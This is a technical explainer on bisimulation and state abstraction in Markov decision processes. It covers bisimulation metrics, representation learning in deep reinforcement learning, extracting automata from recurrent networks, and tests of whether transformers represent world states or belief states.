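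The first step can also separate states that someone wants to keep apart for other reasons. Argyris, Lluch Lafuente and colleagues (2022), in *Minimization of Dynamical Systems over Monoids*, prove for a broad class of systems that each starting partition has exactly one coarsest refinement of the required kind. In the 11-state MDP, separating z from z′ at the start separates u from u′ in the next step and c1 from c3 in the one after that. This leaves 11 blocks, one for each state, so the MDP is not simplified.

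A bisimulation may have to keep more detail than the current reward depends on. In CartPole, a standard task in which an agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the reward depends only on the cart's position and the pole's angle. But Zhang and colleagues point out that predicting later rewards also requires the velocities of both, so a bisimulation has to keep them.

Listing every state quickly becomes impractical as the number of variables grows, since 30 on-off variables already give about a billion states. *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Dean and Givan, 1997) adapts refinement methods for finite automata to work on descriptions of the process in terms of its variables, without listing all the states.

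### What experiments can tell apart

Larsen and Skou justified their definition by the experiments one could perform on a system. Deng and Feng use a simple set of tests. One test always succeeds. We can extend any test t to "do a, then run t", which fails if the system refuses the action a. We can also combine two tests into a third that copies the system in its present state, runs one test on each copy, and succeeds if both do. Deng and Feng prove that, for systems with finitely many states, two states are bisimilar exactly when every such test has the same probability of success from both.

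The need for copying is clearest in systems that differ only in when a choice occurs. In the classic example, two drinks machines take a coin. The first then lets the customer choose tea or coffee, while the second selects a drink when the coin goes in and offers only that one. Both machines allow the same sequences, coin then tea or coin then coffee, but a customer who has paid the second machine may find that the tea button does not work.

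A probabilistic version uses two gambling machines. On each, the player pulls a lever twice and then has either won and can collect a prize, or lost and cannot. The late machine tosses a fair coin at the second pull, while the early machine tosses it at the first pull and reveals the result at the second. On either machine, pulling twice and collecting succeeds with probability 1/2.

Suppose we pull once, copy the machine, and try to pull and collect on both copies. Copies of the late machine toss separate coins, so both win with probability 1/4. Copies of the early machine share a coin that has already landed, so both win with probability 1/2. The machines are therefore not bisimilar.

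Deng and Feng's proof generalises this calculation. Suppose that two states differ by xᵢ in their chances of entering class i after some action, and that a test succeeds from class i with probability pᵢ. If the test is equally likely to succeed after the action from either state, then Σ pᵢxᵢ = 0. This can happen even when the xᵢ are not zero, because the terms can cancel. For the two machines, the late machine's state after one pull has p = 1/2 and x = 1, and the early machine's winning and losing states have p = 1 and p = 0, each with x = −1/2. The sum is 1/2 − 1/2 = 0. Running the test on two copies squares each pᵢ, and the sum becomes 1/4 − 1/2, which is not zero.

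With enough copies, tests can detect every such difference. Deng and Feng show how to construct a test whose nonzero success probabilities are all different. If these probabilities pᵢ satisfy Σ pᵢᵐxᵢ = 0 for every number of copies m, then xᵢ must be zero wherever pᵢ is nonzero, and the argument can be repeated for the remaining classes.

Copying is a strong assumption. It is more reasonable for a computer program, whose memory an experimenter can save and reload, than for the weather. Kwiatkowska and Norman start from Robin Milner's picture of an experimenter pressing buttons on a machine, add random experiments and allow the machine to make internal choices. Their equivalence is coarser than probabilistic bisimulation. Whether two states are indistinguishable therefore depends on which experiments are allowed.

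### Trace equivalence

Without copying, an experimenter can only choose a sequence of actions and record what happens. Two states are trace equivalent if, for every sequence of actions, each sequence of observations has the same probability from both states. Bisimilar states are always trace equivalent, but the gambling machines show that trace equivalent states may not be bisimilar when some of the state is hidden.

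The difference can affect decisions. Suppose the prize is worth 1 and that after the first pull the player may leave with 0.6 instead of pulling again. Ignoring discounting, a fixed plan to pull twice is worth 0.5 on either machine, and a fixed plan to leave is worth 0.6. But a player who can see inside the early machine can pull again when a win is coming and leave otherwise, for an average of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8. Looking inside the late machine reveals nothing about the next pull, so the best average there is 0.6. A player who cannot see inside gets 0.6 from either machine. Castro, Panangaden and Precup, in *Equivalence Relations in Fully and Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, show more generally that the relationship between bisimulation and trace equivalence depends on how much of the state is observable and in what way.

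In a deterministic system, where each action leads to one next state, trace equivalence and bisimulation coincide. Suppose that s and t are trace equivalent and that action a leads from s to s′ and from t to t′. Any action sequence w run from s′ gives the observations that follow a when a and then w are run from s, and the same holds for t′ and t. Since s and t are trace equivalent, these observations are the same, so s′ and t′ are also trace equivalent. Trace equivalent states therefore look the same and each action takes them into the same class with probability 1, so trace equivalence is a bisimulation.

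This argument fails for the gambling machines because the observations after the first pull are an average over two possible states of the early machine. Randomness does not cause this problem when each observation identifies the next state. Zhang, Lipton and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments*, group an agent's possible histories by the futures they predict. The current group, the next action and the observation that follows together determine the next group. The paper proves that this grouping is the coarsest bisimulation of the environment.

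### Comparing two systems

Bisimulation relates states within one system, but it can also compare two systems if we treat them as one. We combine their states, add no transitions between the two systems, and run partition refinement on the result. The systems are bisimilar if every state of each shares a block with some state of the other. If both have a starting state and only behaviour from there matters, it is enough for the two starting states to share a block.

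For example, a 24-hour clock is bisimilar to a 12-hour clock if each of its states is labelled with the time a 12-hour dial would show. The two clocks' 36 states form 12 blocks of three with the same label, such as hours 3 and 15 on the 24-hour clock and hour 3 on the 12-hour clock. Ticking takes all three members of a block to the same next block. But if both clocks ring at 7, and the 24-hour clock stays silent at 19, then no state of either clock is bisimilar to a state of the other. The 12-hour clock rings every 12 hours and the 24-hour clock every 24, so their behaviour eventually differs whichever states they start in.

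Another method is to reduce each system to its coarsest blocks and check whether the reduced systems are identical apart from the names of their states. Reducing both ordinary clocks by their dial readings gives the same 12-state cycle. Zhang and colleagues describe both methods in their work on block MDPs, which are families of environments that share hidden states but display them differently. They have in mind cases such as a robot whose camera has moved, or one washing dishes in a kitchen with new wallpaper. The images change, but the positions of the dishes and the effects of the robot's actions stay the same.

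Both methods match actions by name, so if one robot's "left" has the same effect as another's "right", someone must first translate the actions, as in an MDP homomorphism.

*Approximate Equivalence of Markov Decision Processes* (Even-Dar and Mansour, 2003) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for deciding whether two MDPs are equivalent when all their states are listed in a table.

### A difference of 0.001

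Under exact bisimulation, a small error can separate states that would otherwise share a block. In the 11-state MDP, suppose that action a in u′ gives a reward of 1.001 instead of 1. The first step of partition refinement now separates u′ from u, and a later step separates c3 from c1. This leaves ten blocks instead of eight, and only z and z′ still share one. Yet the value of u′ rises by only 0.001, and that of c3 by only 0.0009. If longer paths led to u and u′, the change would also separate the corresponding states on those paths, however far away they began.

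Lumpability is just as sensitive to small changes in probabilities. If the chance of a nice day after snow in Oz were 0.251 instead of 0.25, rain and snow could no longer be lumped together. This problem arises constantly when probabilities are estimated from data. Suppose that two states each lead to a given block with probability 1/4, and that an observer records 1,000 departures from each. The number of departures to that block will be the same for both states only about one time in fifty, so applying the definition literally would almost always keep the states apart.

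Tolerating small differences makes the search for a compact description harder. Even-Dar and Mansour prove that finding the smallest MDP equivalent to a given one within an error of ε is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. They also argue for measuring the error in transition probabilities by summing the differences over all next states rather than taking the largest. If 100 next states each differ in probability by 0.001, the largest difference is 0.001, but the sum is 0.1.

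## Bisimulation metrics and learned representations

A bisimulation metric assigns a distance to each pair of states, rather than only classifying them as equivalent or not. The distance is zero exactly when the states are bisimilar, and a small change in a reward or a transition probability changes it only slightly. In *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2004) adapted the idea to MDPs from earlier work on verifying probabilistic systems.

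### A distance defined in terms of itself

Two states are far apart if some action earns different rewards in them, or leads from them to next states that are far apart. In symbols,

d(x, y) = the largest value, over actions a, of |r(x, a) − r(y, a)| + γ K(x, y, a),

where K(x, y, a) is the Kantorovich distance between the probabilities of the next states after x and after y. To calculate it, picture the probabilities after x as piles of sand, which we rearrange into the piles for y. Moving an amount m of probability from one state to another costs m times the distance d between those two states. The Kantorovich distance, also known as the Wasserstein or earth mover's distance, is the cost of the cheapest rearrangement.

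The definition has d on both sides, so d is a fixed point, meaning that applying the right-hand side to d gives d again. It is unique because γ is less than 1. The 2004 paper gives rewards and transitions weights that sum to at most 1. The weights here, 1 and γ, follow *Methods for Computing State Similarity in Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns, Castro and colleagues, 2006) and put distances on the same scale as values.

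Suppose each nice day in Oz earns a reward of 1 and other days earn nothing, with γ = 0.9. The forecast after snow differs from the forecast after rain only in giving rain 1/4 less probability and snow 1/4 more. The distance D between rain and snow therefore satisfies D = 0.9 × D/4, so D = 0. The distance E between a nice day and either kind of bad day satisfies E = 1 + 0.9 × E/4, so E is about 1.29. If the chance of a nice day after snow rises to 0.251 and the chance of more snow falls to 0.499, rain and snow can no longer be lumped together, but the distance between them stays close to 0. The optimal rearrangement moves 0.249 from rain to snow and 0.001 from rain to nice, so D = 0.9 × (0.249D + 0.001E), or about 0.0015.

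In the 11-state MDP, each action leads to a single next state, so the Kantorovich distance is the distance between the two next states. Both z and w lead to z, and their rewards differ by 1, so d(z, w) = 1. Action a earns 1 in u and leads to z, while in v it earns 0.1 and leads to w, so d(u, v) = 0.9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8. Since c1 leads to u and c2 to v, d(c1, c2) = 0.9 × 1.8 = 1.62. The bisimilar pairs, such as c1 and c3, are at distance 0. If the reward for a in u′ rises to 1.001, d(u, u′) becomes 0.001 and d(c1, c3) becomes 0.0009, whereas exact bisimulation would split both pairs.

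### The bound on values, and how loose it is

The distance between two states limits how much their optimal values can differ:

|V\*(x) − V\*(y)| ≤ d(x, y).

*A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gives the bound in this form. The proof is by induction on the number of steps to go, with values and distances both starting at zero. Suppose the bound holds with n steps to go. For any action, the values of x and y with n + 1 steps to go differ by at most the difference in reward plus γ times the difference in expected next value. Moving an amount m of probability from one state to another changes the expected next value by at most m times the distance between them, so rearranging x's next-state distribution into y's changes it by at most the sum of these products over all the moves. The values for each action therefore differ by at most d(x, y), and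 so do the values of the best actions.

The bound is exact for u and t, whose values are 1 and 5 and whose distance is 4. But u and v both have value 1 although they are 1.8 apart, and c1 and c2 both have value 0.9 although they are 1.62 apart. In v the agent earns 0.9 less than in u at first and makes up for it at the next step. These two differences cancel in the value, but the metric adds them. The metric also counts actions that no sensible agent would take, so u and w are at distance 1 only because action b earns nothing in u. States with a small distance between them are therefore guaranteed to have similar values, but states that are far apart can have similar values too.

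Some of the looseness comes from comparing actions by name. In *Bounding Performance Loss in Approximate MDP Homomorphisms*, Taylor, Precup and Panangaden (2008) paired each action in one state with its closest match in the other and proved that the resulting bound is never worse. In the 11-state MDP, this lowers the distance between u and v from 1.8 to 1, because a in u is closer to b in v than to a in v. The distance between c1 and c2 falls to 0.9. Neither distance reaches zero, because even the best-matched actions lead to rewards at different times.

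Taylor and colleagues tested their metric on a cross-shaped maze with four arms of six cells and a reward in the centre. As they loosened the tolerance for merging, the number of blocks dropped quickly to six or seven, about one for each distance from the centre. The original metric tended to merge neighbouring cells first, even though neighbours can behave quite differently.

### Merging states that are close

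A metric alone doesn't determine which states to merge, so Ferns, Panangaden and Precup pick some states as seeds and put each remaining state in a block with a seed within distance ε of it. With the weights used here, a block's value differs from the value of any of its members by at most 2ε/(1 − γ).

In *A Foundational Theory of Quantitative Abstraction*, Anwer, López-Rubio and colleagues (2025) define a grouping that doesn't depend on the choice of seeds. They merge two states whenever a chain of steps, each no longer than ε, connects them. This grouping keeps the most detail of all those that merge every pair within ε, because any other can be obtained from it by further merging. The theory covers both finite and continuous state spaces. They also construct a logic whose formulas measure exactly the same distances.

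Chaining can put states that are far apart in the same block. In their running example, state s₁ leads to s₂, which earns a reward of 1 and leads to s₃, where nothing more happens. With γ = 0.9, s₃ is 0.9 from s₁ and 1 from s₂, so ε = 1 merges all three, although s₁ and s₂ are 1.9 apart.

Anwer and colleagues state that planning with these blocks loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ), but this bound fails for chained blocks in general. A counterexample has 101 states, numbered 0 to 100, and the agent never leaves the state it starts in. In state k, action a earns k/100 at every step and action b earns 1 − k/100. With γ = 0.9, neighbouring states are 0.1 apart, so chaining with ε = 0.1 puts all 101 in one block, and the stated bound is 2. The best action is b in state 0 and a in state 100, and it is worth 10 in each. Any policy that treats the two states alike loses at least 5 in one of them. A guarantee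 of this kind requires every member of a block to be close to every other.

### The cost of computing distances

The usual method starts with all distances at zero and applies the definition repeatedly.

| Round | d(z, w) | d(u, v) | d(c1, c2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.8 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.8 | 1.62 |

Three rounds are enough here because every path reaches z or z′ within three steps. In systems with longer loops, the distances converge only gradually. If rewards differ by at most 1, the error after n rounds is at most γⁿ/(1 − γ). Getting it below 0.01 takes 66 rounds for γ = 0.9 and 917 for γ = 0.99.

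Each round also requires solving a separate rearrangement problem for every pair of states and every action. In 2006, with γ = 0.9, Ferns, Castro and colleagues needed 41 seconds to do the exact computation for a grid world with 36 states and two actions, and it failed on grids with 100 and 196 states. Replacing each distribution with ten sampled next states made the larger grids feasible and gave almost equally good groupings, though the 196-state grid took 40 minutes. A robot's camera can produce far too many different images for any method that compares every pair.

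### Training an encoder

Deep reinforcement learning avoids listing states by training an encoder, a neural network φ that turns each observation into a vector of numbers called the representation. The rest of the agent takes this vector as input. Researchers have used bisimulation to shape these vectors in two main ways.

DeepMDP, which Carles Gelada and co-workers published in 2019, trains the encoder with two losses, which penalise errors in predicting the reward and the next representation, φ(x′), from φ(x) and the action. If both predictions match the true probabilities for every observation and action, then observations with the same representation have equal rewards and equal probabilities of reaching each next representation, so they are bisimilar. However, bisimilar observations may still have different representations. An encoder that keeps every pixel can also make perfect predictions,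 so minimising the losses doesn't guarantee that the encoder discards irrelevant detail.

Deep Bisimulation for Control, or DBC, which Amy Zhang and co-workers introduced in 2020, works on distances directly. It takes pairs of observations and trains the encoder to make the distance between their representations match a bisimulation distance. *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) writes this standard loss as the average of

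(‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ − d(x, y))².

Since d(x, y) is unknown, DBC estimates it from the observed rewards and its own predictions of the next representations. It assumes that these predictions are Gaussian distributions, for which a variant of the Kantorovich distance has a simple formula. A single Gaussian fits poorly when, for example, a coin toss sends the agent left or right, because the distribution is centred between the two outcomes, where the agent never goes.

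DBC also drops the maximum over actions and uses Pablo Samuel Castro's on-policy metric, which averages rewards and transitions over the actions that the agent's current policy π takes. The same proof as before shows that this distance bounds the difference in V^π. If the policy always chooses a in the 11-state MDP, the distance between u and w falls from 1 to 0, because the two states differ only in the reward from b. The distance between u and v stays at 1.8.

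Ignoring unused actions makes the representation smaller but ties it to one policy. If the agent later tries b, it needs to tell u from w again. In *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Allen, Parikh and colleagues (2021) argue that full bisimulation can be too strong because it preserves distinctions for policies the agent may never follow. They argue that the on-policy version can be too weak because it has to change whenever the policy does.

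Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, raise another objection. Their example has two states in which the policy earns 0 or 1 with equal probability, but using different actions. The average rewards are equal and the on-policy distance is 0, yet an agent that merged the states could no longer follow its own policy, because it could not choose different actions in them. Their revised measure averages the absolute difference in reward between actions drawn independently in each state, which is 1/2 here. But it gives each of these states a nonzero distance from itself, because two independent draws in the same state can earn different rewards.

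### Collapse and explosion

Representation collapse happens when an encoder gives all observations nearly the same representation. Allen and colleagues point out that this can easily happen when the only training loss is for predicting the next representation, because an encoder that maps every observation to 0 makes that prediction trivial.

Rewards are supposed to prevent this, but in many tasks the agent earns nothing until it reaches a goal. Until then, every reward in its data is 0, so a constant encoder predicts both rewards and next representations perfectly. In DBC, the target distance for a pair of observations is γ times the distance between their predicted successors, so without rewards the only stable distance is zero. The definition of bisimulation gives the same result, since all states are bisimilar when none earns a reward, and a single block is then the correct abstraction.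 But the agent needs to tell states apart to find the reward.

Distances can also grow without limit. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists this explosion, along with collapse, as a weakness of DBC. It can happen, for example, when two observations are as far apart as their successors, but the learned model exaggerates the distance between the successors by 2%. With γ = 0.99, each update then multiplies the old distance by about 1.01 and adds the difference in reward, so the distance keeps growing.

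Allen and colleagues avoid the problem by training the encoder on two tasks that don't involve rewards. One network learns to infer the agent's action from two consecutive representations, and another learns to tell real pairs of consecutive states from fake ones. A constant encoder fails at both tasks. But training without rewards doesn't teach the encoder to discard details that affect the dynamics but not the agent's task.

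### Does the metric help in practice?

The strongest evidence on this question, from 2025, is mixed. Luo and colleagues compared five metric-learning methods with DeepMDP and with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm with no special loss for representations. They used 34 simulated control tasks with many kinds of distracting noise, for a total of 370 combinations. DBC, a common baseline in the field, consistently did worst. DeepMDP and plain SAC, which earlier work had often overlooked, did well.

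Implementation details mattered a great deal. On a task in which a robotic finger turns an object, DeepMDP scored 168 out of 1,000. With layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers in the representation, it scored 926, about the same as SimSR, the best of the metric methods on tasks without images. DBC scored 96 with layer normalisation.

Luo and colleagues also measured how well each encoder ignored noise. Their denoising factor is (N − P)/(N + P), where N is the average distance between representations of randomly chosen observations and P is the average distance between representations of the same underlying state under different noise. The factor is 1 if noise has no effect on the representation and 0 if representations of the same state are as far apart as those of random observations. To isolate the effect of the metric, they trained separate encoders on the metric loss alone, using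 data from the same kind of agent. These encoders filtered out some noise, but less than encoders trained only to predict their next representation. Much of the apparent benefit of metric methods may therefore come from the prediction losses that usually accompany them.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues also found that adding the older metrics to an algorithm could lower its scores. When they added either MICo or SimSR to DrQ-v2, an algorithm that learns from images, it scored lower than DrQ-v2 alone on seven of nine control tasks. With the revised measure and an adjustable balance between rewards and transitions, MICo beat DrQ-v2 on eight tasks and SimSR beat it on all nine. SimSR's score on one reaching task rose from 95 to 857. But the results for the metric methods are averages of three training runs, and the DrQ-v2 scores come from another paper's runs, so small differences mean little.

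### Bisimulation over skills

Huang, Freed and Choset (2026), in *Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models*, return to exact bisimulation but define it over skills instead of single-step actions. The agent plans with these skills, each of which controls it for several steps. Two situations are equivalent if the same skills are available in both, and if each skill earns the same expected discounted reward from both and has the same discounted probability of ending in each equivalence class. The situations a skill passes through before it ends do not have to be equivalent.

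They prove that combining skills into sequences never requires a finer grouping and may allow a coarser one. In the 11-state MDP, if the planner chooses two actions at a time, u and v become equivalent, because from either state every sequence starting with a is worth 1 in total, every sequence starting with b is worth 0, and all sequences end in z. This reduces the eight blocks to seven. If the planner chooses three actions at a time, c1 and c2 also become equivalent, leaving six blocks. Unlike the original eight-block grouping, these coarser groupings are correct only for γ = 0.9.

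Huang and colleagues train an encoder, the skills and a predictive model together. They prove that a perfect solution to the training problem is a bisimulation over skills if the networks are flexible enough, though real training may not reach a perfect solution. Their reward model also has to predict success for every goal in the training data. The encoder must therefore give different representations to places that matter for different goals, which reduces the risk of collapse even when each goal gives a reward only on arrival.

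One experiment tested the link between longer skills and coarser states by limiting how much information the representation could carry. It compared skills of 5 to 20 steps in a maze with a simulated four-legged robot, with three training runs per setting. As the limit tightened, success fell first for the shortest skills. On six tasks from OGBench, a benchmark for reaching goals, the method averaged 60% success, second to 71% for the best of six methods that don't learn a predictive model. A planner that searches a graph of landmarks did better than the method on four of the five mazes where both had results.

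### Reading an agent's representation from outside

If a representation reproduced a bisimulation metric exactly, an outside reader could use its distances to learn which differences mattered for the agent's training task. Two images with the same representation would have equal rewards and equivalent futures, however different they looked. A large distance would mean that some action had different consequences, but it wouldn't identify the action or show when the consequences occurred. In the 11-state MDP, u is at distance 1 from both w, which has the same value as u, and z, which has value 0.

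Real encoders only approximate bisimulation distances, and several losses shape them, so the reader has to check what the learned distances mean. The denoising factor is one check, but it requires knowing which observations show the same underlying state, which is easy in a simulator and hard elsewhere. The check should also include pairs with clearly different rewards, because a collapsed encoder puts equivalent observations close together too.

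Another approach is to train a small network, called a probe, to recover known quantities from the representation, as Huang and colleagues did for the four-legged robot. With 20-step skills, the probe explained 98% of the variation in the robot's position from a representation carrying about 56 bits. With 5-step skills, it explained only 90%, even though the representation carried 121 bits. For the same number of bits, the representation contained less information about joint speeds with the longer skills.

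The planner uses the compressed representation, but the policy that carries out each skill receives the full observation, including joint speeds.

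## Finding a finite-state machine in a trained network

The methods for comparing two systems also apply to a trained network and a finite-state machine. A deterministic finite automaton, or DFA, is a finite-state machine that reads a sequence one symbol at a time. Its current state and the symbol it reads determine its next state, and each state either accepts or rejects the sequence read so far. Researchers look for a DFA in a network by comparing the network's responses after different sequences and by trying to read the DFA's state from the network's activations.

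### When two histories lead to the same state

Suppose a sequence of 0s and 1s is acceptable if it doesn't contain 000. The sequences 1 and 10 are both acceptable, and both remain so if the next symbol is 0. But adding 00 to each gives 100, which is acceptable, and 1000, which is not. A machine that applies the rule must therefore be in different states after 1 and after 10. The same continuations are acceptable after 1 and after 0101, so the machine can be in the same state after both.

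Two histories are Myhill–Nerode equivalent if, whenever the same continuation is added to both, including the empty one, the rule accepts both results or rejects both. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, from the late 1950s, a DFA can apply a rule exactly when the histories fall into finitely many equivalence classes, and the smallest such DFA has one state per class. The rule against 000 needs four states: three for acceptable histories that end in no 0s, one 0 or two 0s, and one for histories that already contain 000. Checking that brackets balance would need infinitely many states, because there is no limit to the number of brackets that can be open at once.

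This is trace equivalence applied to histories, and in a deterministic system it coincides with bisimulation. A recurrent neural network keeps a list of numbers, its state vector, and updates it after each symbol. If two histories produce the same state vector, the network responds identically to every continuation, so if it applies the rule perfectly, the two histories must be in the same class. Each state vector that occurs therefore maps to one state of the smallest DFA. This map satisfies the commuting condition, but it may be extremely complicated.

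### Extracting an automaton from a recurrent network

*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) uses L\*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. L\* builds a DFA from the answers to two kinds of query: whether a given sequence is acceptable, and whether a proposed DFA is correct. If the proposed DFA is wrong, the answer must include a counterexample, which is a sequence that the DFA misclassifies.

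For the rule against 000, L\* first proposes a DFA with one state that accepts everything. The counterexample 000 shows that the continuation 00 separates the history 0 from the empty history, so L\* adds a second state. The new DFA still accepts 000, which now shows that the continuation 0 separates 00 from 0, so L\* adds a third. Trying these continuations after other short histories reveals a fourth state, for 000, which makes the DFA correct.

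A trained network can classify any single sequence, but nobody can run it on all sequences to check a whole DFA. Weiss and colleagues approximate this check with a second, rougher automaton, whose states are regions of the space of state vectors:

1. Start with a single region.
2. Explore the regions and the proposed DFA in parallel, symbol by symbol.
3. If the DFA and the network disagree about a sequence, return it to L\* as a counterexample.
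4. If one region corresponds to two different DFA states, find a continuation that separates those states, add it to the histories that led to the region, and run the network on the results. If the network disagrees with the DFA, return that sequence as a counterexample. Otherwise the region is too coarse, so split it and explore again.
5. Stop when the two automata agree or time runs out.

The rule against 000 is one of the Tomita grammars, a standard set of seven test languages. The method recovered all seven from trained networks in under two seconds each. With randomly generated languages, it recovered exactly the intended language in 36 of 54 trials.

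Extraction also exposed errors that ordinary testing had missed. A network trained to recognise simple email addresses made no mistakes on 40,000 training examples and 2,000 test examples, but the method quickly found that the network accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign.

Each counterexample is certain because the researchers check it against the network itself. Agreement between the two automata is less conclusive, because both can still differ from the network on some sequence. One extraction stopped at a two-state DFA that matched its network poorly. Even a perfect match would describe only the network's behaviour, not how the state vector encodes the DFA's state.

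### Sequence compression and distinction

Transformers, the networks behind most current language models, can use every earlier token (the unit of text or other data that they read and predict), so they do not have to compress the past into one state vector. They may therefore predict well without treating different token sequences alike when those sequences lead to the same state of the finite-state machine.

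A common test checks whether a model's most probable next token is legal. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) use a variant of Connect-4 to show how weak this test can be. Players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, and a move is legal if its column has room. With 1,000 rows, a model that picks columns at random and ignores the game so far still predicts a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

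Their own tests use longer continuations. They count a continuation as accepted if the model gives each token a probability above a threshold, usually 1%. The compression test takes two histories that lead to the same state and samples 30 continuations that the model accepts after one. The pair fails if the model rejects any of them after the other. The distinction test takes two histories that lead to different states and finds the shortest continuations that separate them, meaning those that are acceptable after one but not the other. Recall is the share of these that the model also accepts after one but not the other. Precision is the share of the model's own separating continuations that actually separate the histories.

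Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan, whose map has 4,580 intersections. The true state consists of the current intersection and the destination. They also tested transformers that other researchers had trained on the board game Othello.

| Training data | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan, shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
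| Manhattan, random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Othello, tournament games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Othello, synthetic games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Both Manhattan models predicted a legal next turn almost every time. A linear probe, which decodes a quantity as a weighted sum of activations, recovered the current intersection in 91% of cases for the shortest-paths model and 99% for the random-walks model. The random-walks model scored 100% on compression when continuations were one turn long, but 50% on the full test.

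The errors mattered when the researchers forced detours. The shortest-paths model normally completed 99% of its routes, but only 6% when each move had a 10% chance of being replaced by the legal turn that the model ranked lowest. With the same detours, the random-walks model still completed every route, despite its mediocre compression score. The compression test may therefore be too severe. It fails a pair of histories even if a turn has a probability of 1.1% after one and 0.9% after the other.

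The same pattern appeared when language models from 2024 and earlier had to work out where three people were sitting. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that gave enough information, but it passed the compression test for only 21% of states. Qwen 1.5 110B did best of the eight models on that test, with 53% of states.

### What a model learns from a few examples

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, test whether a model relies on a proposed state when it learns something new. In their inductive-bias probe, they give each state a random label, 0 or 1, and train the model further on a small sample of histories labelled by state. They then compare its predictions for other histories and repeat the procedure with new labels. A model that generalises by state should give the same prediction for histories that share a state, and often different predictions for histories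 that do not. The researchers score these two properties separately, on scales where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model.

On a task in which a token moves along a line of five positions, a transformer scored 0.48 for respecting states and 0.68 for distinguishing them, while a recurrent network (an LSTM) scored 0.78 and 0.92. In Othello, the transformer scored 0.70 and 0.62. An identical transformer not previously trained on the game scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict moves had not helped the model learn these new functions of the board.

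Vafa and colleagues found that the models tended to group positions with the same legal next moves. When they trained a model to output the board, it often produced a wrong board with the same legal moves as the true one. In terms of partition refinement, such a model has grouped states by what is immediately observable but has not finished splitting the groups by what happens later. In the example of 000, it would group the histories 1 and 10 together.

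The researchers found a similar gap in physics. A transformer with 109 million parameters predicted planetary orbits with an R² (the share of variance explained) above 0.9999. They then trained it to predict gravitational force and fitted formulas to its predictions. They got a different formula for each sample of solar systems, and none was Newton's law.

The probe changes the network's weights, so a low score is evidence about how the network learns. The original network may still have computed the state for its original task.

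### Belief states

Even a perfect predictor may not know the state of a system that is random and partly hidden. A hidden Markov model is a Markov chain that produces a visible token at each step but whose states are hidden. The predictor's belief state is the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far. For the forecaster in Oz who records only whether it rained, the belief state on the third dry day in a row is 2/7 for nice weather and 5/7 for snow.

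In general, let η be the belief, written as a row of probabilities, and let T⁽ˣ⁾ be the matrix whose entries give the probability of producing token x while moving from one hidden state to another. After x appears, the new belief is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**),

where **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator makes the probabilities sum to 1. Histories with the same belief give every continuation the same probability, which makes belief states a probabilistic counterpart of Myhill–Nerode classes.

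In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on tokens from small hidden Markov models. They then checked whether the residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to, represented beliefs about the hidden state. In one process with three hidden states, the possible beliefs form a fractal pattern inside a triangle. A linear map from the 64 numbers in the final residual stream reproduced this pattern closely, and the fit improved during training. When the researchers shuffled which belief was paired with which token history, the fitted pattern collapsed to a point.

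A second process produces two random bits and then a third that shows whether they differ. The first bit doesn't help predict the second, but a predictor must remember it to get the third right. Distances between the transformer's representations matched distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95) much better than they matched distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). The transformer had therefore kept distinctions that mattered only for predicting later tokens. The layers together contained the full set of beliefs, though no single layer did.

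The number of possible joint states grows quickly when several hidden processes run at once. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined five independent processes into one stream of tokens. Tracking every combination of states would take 242 dimensions, but the trained transformer used about 10, the number needed to track each process separately.

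Evidence from natural language is weaker. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) had a language model write ordinary text while pushing its activations in one of eight directions. The active direction changed occasionally, always to a neighbour on a ring. A linear probe on a smaller transformer trained on this text recovered the correct beliefs about the active direction with an R² of 0.49. But a control model, trained on text that jumped between the directions without following the ring, reached 0.41 on the same text. Most of the score therefore reflects recognising the current direction from the words, and only the remaining 0.08 is evidence that the model learned how the directions follow one another.

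In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched Gemma-2-9B, a language model in which no structure had been planted. In five of 13 groups of features that looked like belief states, a mixture of the features predicted next tokens better than any single feature in the group did. Changing the activations gave supporting evidence for only one of those five, and Levinson describes the findings as preliminary.

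### Decoded states and used states

A probe can show that the activations contain information about a state. The network may not use that information, or the probe may be computing the state from a record of recent tokens. Shai and colleagues used linear probes, which can compute little themselves, but they did not test whether the transformer used the beliefs to make its predictions.

In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trained small transformers on four-state hidden Markov models until their predictions were nearly optimal. In the easiest setting, where tokens revealed the most about the hidden state, a linear probe recovered the beliefs about that state with an R² of 0.93. But probing an untrained transformer gave almost the same error (0.032, against 0.029 after training), and using only the last four tokens gave an error of 0.027. In these processes recent tokens largely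 determine the belief, and even a transformer with random weights passes on information about those tokens.

X also grouped the activations into four clusters and compared the transitions between clusters with the true transition probabilities. Training made little difference in the easiest setting. In the middle setting, training reduced the error from 0.271 to 0.221, compared with 0.355 for shuffled labels. In the hardest setting, the trained network's clusters did no better than shuffled labels.

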